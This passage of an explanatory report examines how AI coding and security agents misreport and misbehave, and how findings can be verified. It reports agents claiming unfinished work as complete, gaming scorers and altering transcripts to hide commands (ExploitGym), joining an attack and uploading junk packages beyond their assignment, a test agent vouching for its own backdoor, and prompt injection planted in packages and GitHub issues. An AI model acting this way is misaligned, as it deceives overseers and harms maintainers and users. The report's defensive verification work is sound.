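In the test of four coding agents, the researchers still confirmed 13 cases in which an agent claimed more than it had achieved. Codex CLI began one message by saying that both functions were implemented, then mentioned that its own tests had failed because a package was missing. Someone who read only the opening would have got the wrong idea.

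In *AgentSWE* (2026), where agents built or improved other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, and in all nine the agent claimed that the work was complete. In four, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, vouched for a file that differed from every version it had run. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports in which an agent admitted failure or only partial success.

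An agent's admission of failure therefore seems much more believable than a claim of success. "No vulnerabilities found" is a claim of success because it implies that the agent searched properly, so it deserves as much suspicion as "all tests pass".

There is also some evidence that the problem is growing. Tang and colleagues, whose data Yang's team built on, found that false self-reports had become a larger share of the problems developers raise with coding agents. Part of that increase may be because agents now make fewer other mistakes.

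Agents also differ in whether they correct a user. In the test with shortcuts, some users insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash went along with this in all six replies without mentioning the contradiction, while Claude Code, Opus 5, Fable 5 and Kimi K3 never did. An engineer who wrongly tells an agent that a suspicious package belongs to the company might therefore get a correction from one product and agreement from another.

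### Scanner alerts and old flaws presented as discoveries

An agent can also overstate something real. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, describes two versions of this.

In one type of failure, an agent reports every alert from a scanner as a confirmed vulnerability, even though many of the alerts are false. An alert may show only that a line of code matches a rule. The agent's report adds a severity rating and a description of how an attack would work, but no further evidence that the flaw exists.

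An agent may also report a real flaw that maintainers fixed years ago. Maintainers often fix vulnerabilities without requesting a CVE or announcing the fix. A model that was trained on the code change may later describe the old flaw as new, and a search of the CVE catalogue will not reveal the mistake.

Both kinds of report look like original research. A maintainer can detect a repackaged fix, because the fix is still in the project's history and a reproducer should no longer trigger the bug in the current version. Ding and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they call repackaged fixes undetectable by any lookup. But the maintainer has to think to check the history, and a confident report gives them no reason to do so.

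The survey does not measure how often either version happens, and it describes the second as a possibility rather than an observed behavior. The nearest documented case is again the 2025 attack, in which Claude presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The closest measurement for open-source code is the review of early OSS Scanner findings, about one in nine of which were duplicates.

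Models may handle false alarms better than the survey suggests. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested 11 model configurations on 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each pair made up of a vulnerable function and its repaired version. The models were given notes from an analysis tool, some of them deliberately false, and asked to find vulnerabilities.

When a note falsely warned that a repaired function lacked a safety check, the models often looked for the check and found it, and their accuracy never fell significantly. Several models missed more real vulnerabilities when a note falsely stated that a check was present. Their detection rate was as much as 19 percentage points lower than with true notes about the same operations. The models also disputed false warnings in their answers far more often than false assurances.

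An agent is therefore more likely to pass on a scanner's false all-clear than its false alarm, and the false all-clear is the more dangerous error. However, the models in this experiment saw one function at a time. An agent that can search the whole project and run the code might catch more of the false all-clears.

### Text planted in the material under inspection

An agent that inspects a package reads text that an attacker may have written. The model receives this text together with its instructions and cannot reliably tell the two apart, so an attacker can write instructions to the agent in the package. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

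In December 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported that eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2, an npm package imitating an add-on for a popular tool, contained a message to AI scanners. The message had no effect on the program. The package had been on npm since February 2024, had 18,988 downloads, and was still available when the article appeared. WinBuzzer's *PyPI Malware Wave Exposes Weak AI Malware Scanner Boundary* (2026) reported similar messages in a wave of malicious PyPI packages in June 2026.

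Neither article shows that a message fooled a scanner. An analysis quoted in Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) concludes that such a message can confuse a poorly designed system or make its model refuse to continue. Rule-based scanners and tools that watch what a program does still work.

In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, the largest count so far, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, proposed code changes and comments for text that an agent receives but a person reading the page does not see. They found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. Nineteen were meant to steal passwords or other secrets, and eight were meant to dictate the agent's verdict. More than half targeted an agent run by the project itself, usually one that sorts new issues.

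The count is a minimum because it leaves out visible text and text inside source code. It also leaves out packages in registries, so it can't be used to estimate how often an agent that checks packages would encounter such a message.

Nakibly and Babo then tried all 43 attacks on five models with simulated tools. Four of the models never carried out the instructions. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, carried out at least part of them in eight cases (19%), including four of the eight attempts to dictate a verdict. So the stronger models now rarely obey planted text, at least in the attacks people have used. But a project would want a small, fast model like Luna for an agent that reads every new issue.

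The stronger models failed differently, by returning no answer in many of the 43 cases (22 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 16 for Claude Sonnet 5.5). A refusal stops the attack but leaves the item unexamined. If the surrounding system records a missing answer as "nothing found", it clears an item that was never examined.

Liu and Gao report that Alexopoulos and colleagues used misleading descriptions of code changes to hide 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from commercially used AI review systems, while Thornton found that misleading comments had no significant effect on frontier models in a test of 100 samples. The difference is probably due in part to how much effort the researchers put into the misleading text. A low success rate for attacks found in the wild is therefore weak evidence about what a determined attacker could do.

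A reader of the agent's report sees an ordinary verdict and explanation, and may see nothing unusual in the inspected item either. When Nakibly and Babo checked on November 10, 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with the hidden text intact.

The base-rate problem also arises when models search for planted text. Of the items that reached human reviewers in the GitHub study, OpenAI models had labelled 1,019 as attacks, and the reviewers confirmed 32 of these (3%). The reviewers found the other 11 attacks among items the models had given milder labels.

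### Working towards the score

Developers train and test agents with automatic checks that produce a score, and an agent may learn to satisfy the check without doing the job. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes coding agents that had to write a software library and could see their test scores. They appeared to succeed, but they had put what the tests checked for into a throwaway demonstration program and left the library unused or unwritten. One of the PoVSmith tests had a similar fault because it reported a flaw after only comparing version numbers.

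The largest known case began in July 2026, when OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks agents to exploit known vulnerabilities. Some tasks were accidentally impossible to solve. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

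Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many were already sure that their own task was impossible. They recognised that the attack was outside their assignment but joined anyway, partly because they thought it would help the other agents.

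The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved the task. Some therefore developed ways to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. METR found such changes in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%). All the changes it found were small tests.

This figure covers only agents that had already joined the message board, so it is weak evidence about agents doing ordinary work. It is probably too low even for the agents on the board. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable", and they know their automatic search missed some cases.

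In all the reasoning METR examined, the agents aimed to fool the scorer rather than a human reader. But an altered transcript would mislead an incident responder or auditor just as well, so a transcript such as FutureSearch's is much weaker evidence if the agent could change what goes into it.

Newer models still have this problem, including those that are very good at finding vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol, which Calif used to find the critical flaw in PHP, was among the models involved. Such a model can still try to raise its score when a task turns out to be impossible.

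### Actions outside the assignment

To finish a task, agents sometimes do things nobody asked for. On May 11 and 12, 2026, more than 2,000 junk packages appeared on RubyGems, the Ruby package registry. Its maintainers stopped accepting new users for about four days. In September, researchers Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx attributed the uploads to a swarm of OpenAI agents, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026).

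Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and 15 listed "oai" as the author. This is weaker evidence than the agents' behaviour, because anyone can choose such a name. The group that uploaded packages in June had retrieved 49 of the same files as agents the researchers had previously found on a German wiki. The May group retrieved different files but used the same methods.

The May packages mostly collected public data from British local government. The agents had probably received a harmless research task and used the registry to get around limits on how they could fetch information. Whoever read the agents' answers might have seen only correct facts about local councils, but the packages looked to the registry's maintainers like a large attack with no obvious purpose.

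In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent running Claude Mythos 5 used a second account to vouch for its own harmful change to an open-source project. The test ran with the developers' cyber safeguards switched off (The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026)).

Smaller oversteps are easier to miss. The FutureSearch agent deleted the cached malware without being asked. An agent in the collection of coding-assistant failures made an unauthorised configuration change and then repeatedly claimed to have undone it. Both cases came to light because someone was watching closely. How often agents overstep in routine security work is unknown.

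### Readers who trust well-written text

Whether these errors cause harm depends partly on who reads the result. Ding and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kabir and colleagues in which people liked AI-written explanations for their clarity and structure, even when they were wrong. Maintainers used to treat a clear, well-organised report as a sign of careful work, but clarity and organisation are now very weak evidence of it.

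In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge AI answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. The participants could not check the answers themselves, and half of the answers were wrong. One group of 25 people saw only the answers, while other groups of the same size also saw different kinds of explanation. The shares of wrong answers accepted are calculated from the published rates.

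| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of correct answers by 14 percentage points and of wrong answers by 5, a difference of only about five judgements in a group this small. The figures better support the finding that people accepted about half of the wrong answers regardless of what they were shown. A manager who can't read the code is in much the same position when given a vulnerability report.

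People who can read the code do seem to check findings against it. In *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026), 24 participants judged scanner findings that came with AI-written explanations. They trusted explanations with a checkable trail of evidence no more than plain-text ones. In interviews, they said they relied on their own reading and valued the trail because it led them quickly to the right part of the code.

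Those participants had been asked to judge findings, but people who are busy with another task check much less carefully. *Are You Sure?* (2026) describes an experiment in which attackers influenced agents to deceive their users. Over 92% of the attacks went unnoticed, although 75.9% of participants said they checked the agents' work. Trust in the agents was high, with 97.0% of participants trusting them to do tasks correctly. One explained that he trusted the AI's logic and looked only for simple syntax errors.

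In the two scenarios that involved code, 0% and 9.1% of technical professionals noticed the deception, compared with 8.1% and 13.5% of general users. These percentages are consistent with a group of only 11 professionals, which would be too few to show that expertise makes people worse at noticing. But the results suggest that a company can't count on its engineers to catch an agent's mistakes while they are working on something else.

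## How a finding can be verified

Busy engineers rarely notice an agent's mistakes by reading its report, so they need checks that don't depend on how convincing the report is. The fastest take seconds and can remove some bad findings before anyone runs code.

### Looking things up

A script can check whether the file named in a finding is in the repository, whether the function is in that file, whether the registry lists the version, and whether the CVE is in the public catalogue. It has to use the exact version that the finding concerns, since functions are moved or renamed between releases. A missing function nearly always invalidates a finding, as with the invented curl crash. A missing CVE is less conclusive, because the catalogue does not show the details of flaws still under embargo.

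Asking a model to answer from memory does not verify a finding. In *Refute-or-Promote*, Agarwal (2026) reports that agents twice refused a task because they treated a real CVE number as nonexistent.

A successful lookup shows only that the finding is about real code. *ANYPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Wasmtime, which runs WebAssembly code. A bug report claimed that one line could cause unpredictable behaviour by copying zero bytes from a null memory address. The line existed and did make that copy, but a change to the rules of the programming language Rust had made such copies harmless.

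### Running the reproducer again

The next check is to have someone else run the reproducer, since the agent that wrote it may have misread or invented the result. AnyPoC, the system that Zhao and colleagues built, gives this job to a separate agent. It works through a bug report as follows:

1. An analyser compares the report with the code and documentation, and rejects it if the facts are wrong.
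2. A generator writes a reproducer and revises it until it seems to trigger the fault. It then has to run the final version once more and save the logs. It may also give up.
3. A checker, which cannot see the generator's reasoning, reads the report, the reproducer and the logs. It writes down what it would expect to see if the fault is real, such as a particular error message.
4. The checker copies the reproducer into a fresh workspace and runs it again.
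5. It looks for the expected sign in its own logs, which it trusts over the generator's. It also judges whether a real user or attacker could cause the same situation.

The checker must state which output would confirm the bug before it reruns the test, so it can't easily count some other odd output as success. In one case, the report claimed that a large number would overflow a smaller storage space. The confirming output was an error from a tool that detects such overflows. The checker ran the test in several settings, but the error never appeared, so it rejected the reproducer.

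The researchers tested AnyPoC on 96 real bugs and 96 false reports from seven large projects and judged every reproducer by hand. The last column is calculated from their counts.

| System | Real bugs with a valid reproducer (of 96) | False reports rejected (of 96) | Share of its reproducers that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.5 | 43 | 4 | 23% |
| AnyPoC with the same model | 62 | 82 | 76% |
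| Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex | 47 | 14 | 28% |
| AnyPoC with the same model | 61 | 92 | 91% |

The ordinary agents produced a "reproducer" for nearly every false report. Some of these reproducers were separate programs that only imitated the software they were supposed to test. Both models are about a year old, so newer agents may do better without help.

The test somewhat favours AnyPoC, because half of the false reports were ones it had already rejected in an earlier search. The other half were reports that people had filed with the projects. Of those 48, the two versions of AnyPoC rejected 40 and 47, while the ordinary agents rejected 3 and 8, so AnyPoC's advantage holds even without the reports it had already rejected.

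In practice, far fewer reports are true. Zhao and colleagues' own bug-finding agent had produced 1,214 reports on these projects, of which 48 were real bugs. If the Codex version's rates held for all of them, it would return about 109 reproducers, of which only a third would be valid. A person would still have to check each one, but checking 109 reproducers is much less work than checking 1,214 reports.

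AnyPoC also rejected about 30% of the real bugs, so a failed attempt at a reproducer is weak evidence that a report is false. Of the false reports it rejected, the analyser, which is the first stage, caught 72% on average, the generator 21% and the checker 7%. The reports caught by the checker had come with reproducers that appeared to work.

Rerunning a reproducer can't show that it measures the wrong thing. Agarwal describes one for wolfSSL that was supposed to detect secret values leaking from the library but instead detected values it had computed itself. It would have given the same wrong result on any machine, so someone has to read the reproducer as well as run it.

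### Letting a detector decide

Verifying a finding also requires judging whether the output of a run shows a fault. For memory errors, an ordinary tool called a sanitizer can do this. It adds checks to the program's memory accesses and reports the type and location of any error it finds.

*SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of known flaws built using sanitizers. It accepts a reproducer only if the sanitizer reports the expected error, and a patch only if that error disappears. The agent's explanation does not affect either decision.

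Memory sanitizers can verify only some kinds of flaw. SEC-bench contains only C and C++ projects and only errors that these sanitizers detect. They would miss a web shop that shows one customer another customer's orders, or a malicious package that sends passwords to an attacker, because every memory access in these cases is correct.

Even a memory error can be hard to reproduce. In one study, agents tried to reproduce 898 known vulnerabilities that already had sanitizer reports, and succeeded with 200 (22%). The success rate was 62% for the programming language mruby and 4% for PHP, a much larger project. Old flaws often appear only with particular compiler settings and library versions. Agents have improved since 2025, but a single failed attempt to reproduce a flaw is still weak evidence that the flaw doesn't exist.

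### Trying the same input on a fixed version

A crash shows that the program has a fault, but not necessarily the reported one. If the same input doesn't crash a version with the reported flaw fixed, that flaw probably caused the crash. Known CVEs usually have a fixed version. For a new finding, someone has to write the patch first, and an incorrect patch can also stop the crash.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEC-bench Pro*, tested this check on 344 known flaws in the Linux kernel and two browser engines. They ran each reproducer on the vulnerable version, on the repaired version and on the latest one. Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted the 137 kernel flaws and truly reproduced 106. Three ways of grading its work gave different results:

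| Rule for accepting a reproducer | Flaws credited | Credited correctly | Successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| It crashes the vulnerable version | 116 | 106 | 0 |
| It crashes the vulnerable version but not the repaired one | 52 | 50 | 56 |
| A model judges the logs from all three versions | 102 | 99 | 7 |

The first rule accepts crashes that have nothing to do with the flaw. The second is too strict because it rejects valid reproducers when the repaired version does not finish cleanly. Sometimes the repaired version exited with a harmless error code or the run stopped for a technical reason. In other cases, the patch left a related flaw that the same input could still reach. With one kernel CVE, the repaired version still crashed for this reason, while the latest version rejected the input cleanly.

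Across all agents in the study, the model judge had 99.1% precision and 97.2% recall. These figures may be slightly too high, because the judge was scored against answers from the same manual review that corrected it. The judge made no mistakes on the browser engines, where the crash logs name the exact file and line. It was reliable mainly because it worked from logs of real runs.

### Judging whether the setup is realistic

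A reproducer can trigger the right flaw under conditions that no attacker could create. SEC-bench Pro therefore runs each kernel reproducer with the privileges that an attacker would have. Ordinary users can reach 98 of the 137 kernel flaws, and for these the benchmark gives no credit to a reproducer that works only for an administrator.

Other benchmarks use a small test program to feed data straight into an internal function. *AgenticRepair* (2026) avoids these benchmarks because users do not reach the software that way. PoVSmith's tests also bypass the route a user would take, since they call a method inside the application directly.

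Judging whether a finding is realistic sometimes requires knowing what the software is for. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents INFRASCOPE, a system that takes a known flaw and looks for similar ones in related AI software. It tests candidates in a sandbox where it can, yet 7 of the 31 flaws it reported were false. In two of these, the test worked but didn't let anyone do anything they weren't already allowed to do. One showed that a notebook tool runs whatever code its user types, which is the tool's purpose. The other relied on a suspicious file that could come only from the person operating the system.

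A test environment may differ from the real one. *Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) notes that some software is hard to simulate accurately because it needs special hardware or a login service run by another company. An attack can succeed against a simplified substitute but fail in reality, or the reverse. The paper also warns that a working attack may fall outside what a project has promised to defend against.

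### Asking another model

Dong and colleagues decided against having a second model judge a finding by reading only the report, because the report may bias the model and because a made-up claim is hard to recognise without checking the code. They did not measure the effect, but Agarwal describes a case of it.

In a search of OpenSSL with more than 80 agents, all ten reviewers confirmed a reported flaw that would have helped an attacker decrypt messages. A separate agent then compiled OpenSSL and ran three tests. The software gave identical responses in the two cases that an attacker would have needed to tell apart, so the flaw did not exist. The reviewers had all made the same wrong assumption about what happens after a certain check succeeds.

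Reviewers can also be wrong when they unanimously reject a finding. In Agarwal's search of lcms2, a colour-management library, the reviewers dismissed a flaw because triggering it seemed to require a file of at least 174 MB. Another agent, told to look for a way to make the attack work, found a 4.8 KB trigger, and the flaw received a CVE.

Ten reviewers add less than they seem to because they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would provide as much information, where *n* is the number of judges and *r* the average correlation:

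*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) = about 3.5

This agrees with the researchers' own estimate. With the same correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

A model from another developer is a better reviewer than a second copy of the model that produced the finding, though it is not fully independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer, and also between models that are individually more accurate.

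In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, most likely written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found more, but still only 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than this mixed pair, so the gain may have come more from using a stronger reviewer than from using a different one. A small model from another developer was no better than the original model. The reviewers had only text to read.

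Rerunning the whole search with a different model also turns up new flaws. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) ran 24 combinations of model and software on one production codebase. Together they found 265 confirmed security flaws, but the best combination found only 60.4% of them in two runs. Of the 265 flaws, 38 (14.3%) were each found by only one model. A team that kept only the findings on which two models agreed would have discarded those 38.

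Galea Curmi and Wilde have each model recheck its own findings, but only to filter out weak ones. They require a working test before reporting anything to a maintainer.

A second opinion is probably least useful when the first agent's verdict is "not affected". Liu and Gao found that false assurances mislead models more than false alarms do, and if that verdict is wrong, the agent's explanation of why the product is safe is a false assurance.

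### Rechecking a random sample

A company can estimate how often verdicts of "not affected" are wrong by having people recheck a random sample of them, though no single test can settle any one verdict.

Suppose an agent has closed 400 cases as "not affected", and engineers recheck 60 at random and find no mistakes. If 5% of the verdicts were wrong, the chance of drawing 60 correct ones would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so the true error rate is probably below 5%. In general, if *n* random checks find no errors, the error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. This rule, called the rule of three, comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for the error rate *p*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

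A single mistake among the 60 would raise the upper limit to nearly 8%. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 checks with no mistakes, drawn from a large collection of cases.

The rule works only if the sample is random. Engineers who pick the quickest cases, or the ones the agent was most confident about, learn little about the rest. They also have to recognise the agent's mistakes, which is easier if they reach their own verdict before reading the agent's. People will still miss some, as the revised labels in VEX-Bench show.

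Different kinds of verdict need separate samples because a single average can hide differences in their error rates. In *Beyond True or False* (2026), a study of the reasoning in vulnerability reports, researchers rechecked 400 verdicts by a model judge. The judge was wrong in 1.5% of the cases where it had accepted an explanation and 9.0% of those where it had rejected one. If one kind of verdict is rare, people may be able to check every instance. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), researchers rechecked every finding that a judge had matched to a known flaw, but only a sample of the far more numerous unmatched ones.

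Even a low error rate among closed cases can mean that the agent missed many affected products. If 5% of the 400 verdicts are wrong, it missed 20. If it correctly marked 30 others as affected, it found only 30 of 50, a recall of 60%. The clean sample of 60 can't rule this out.

### Seeding with known cases

The company can measure the agent's recall by adding cases with known answers to its queue. If engineers add 30 affected products and the agent recognises all of them, then by the rule of three, its miss rate on such cases is below about 10%, with 95% confidence.

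The seeded cases have to resemble the real ones. Famous CVEs make poor seeds because they may have been in the model's training data, so recent or unpublished cases are better. The company also needs to seed harmless cases, because otherwise an agent that labels every case as "affected" would get a perfect score.

*Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026) takes its harmless cases from repositories that developers have already patched. GPT-5.5 was the best of 27 models at locating flaws, but it also often reported files in patched repositories. Some of IBM's Granite models did well on the patched repositories only because they did not engage with the task. A patched repository may also contain another real flaw, so someone should check an unexpected alarm before counting it as false.

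Seeds are also useful for testing a panel of models. Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted examples to find which mistakes the models share and to choose a voting method before applying it to new cases.

### Keeping records that others can check

All of these checks are easier to repeat if the agent's system saves the exact commands, the complete output, the software version and a hash of each file. Another person can then rerun the same test on the same files.

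Something other than the agent should write the records used to verify a finding, since some agents have learned to alter their own transcripts. SEC-bench Pro runs its kernel tests through a program outside the agent's sandbox, so the agent can submit a reproducer but can't affect how the run goes or what the log contains.

Song excluded one run from the experiment because its records were incomplete. A Claude session had copied the results of the original model's reviews into files and kept no raw output. In the excluded run, 92% of the error descriptions also appeared word for word in the script that had written the files, so Song could not tell whether a reviewer had ever produced them. The other models' records were better, and they showed that the scoring had counted 14 failed reviews as reviews with no findings.

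Hashes can also show that a secret report existed on a certain date. Anthropic (2026) records each finding in a structured document with the project, the location in the code, the description, the steps to reproduce the flaw, the severity ratings so far, and a hash of the reproducer. It publishes a SHA-3-512 hash of this document in its ledger before it tells the maintainer. At that stage the public sees only the hash and the date.

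Anthropic normally publishes the report once the embargo ends. Anyone can then calculate the report's hash and compare it with the hash published earlier. If they match, Anthropic has not changed the report since it published the hash. If Anthropic edits a report, the new text gets its own ledger entry with a new hash, and the old entry stays, marked as withdrawn. If Anthropic withdraws the published text of a report, only outsiders who saved a copy can still check it.

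A matching hash shows that Anthropic has not rewritten the report since publishing the hash, for example to make it look more accurate than it was. It does not show that the flaw is real, because the hash of a completely mistaken report would also match.

### What the checks cost in human time

Few studies report how many hours people spent checking findings. Three of AnyPoC's developers used it to sort about 2,700 reports and found 121 new bugs, 108 of which the projects' own developers have confirmed. The three compare their effort with that of six firms Anthropic hired to review 1,900 findings. Neither group's hours are reported, and the firms also rated severity and dealt with maintainers, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much time AnyPoC saves.

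The number of reproducers that people have to inspect is a better guide. AnyPoC cost about $5 per report with Claude, roughly twice as much as Claude Code alone. Zhao and colleagues also ran Claude Code twice, which cost nearly the same as AnyPoC. This produced 366 reproducers for the 192 reports, with valid ones for 56 of the real bugs. AnyPoC produced 82 reproducers, with valid ones for 62 of the real bugs. If a person needs half an hour to inspect each reproducer, checking Claude Code's would take 183 hours and checking AnyPoC's would take 41.

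Rechecking a random sample of the closed cases saves time because the sample can be small. VEX-Bench's annotators needed half an hour per case. At that rate, rechecking 60 of the 400 closed cases would take about 30 hours, compared with 200 hours for all of them.
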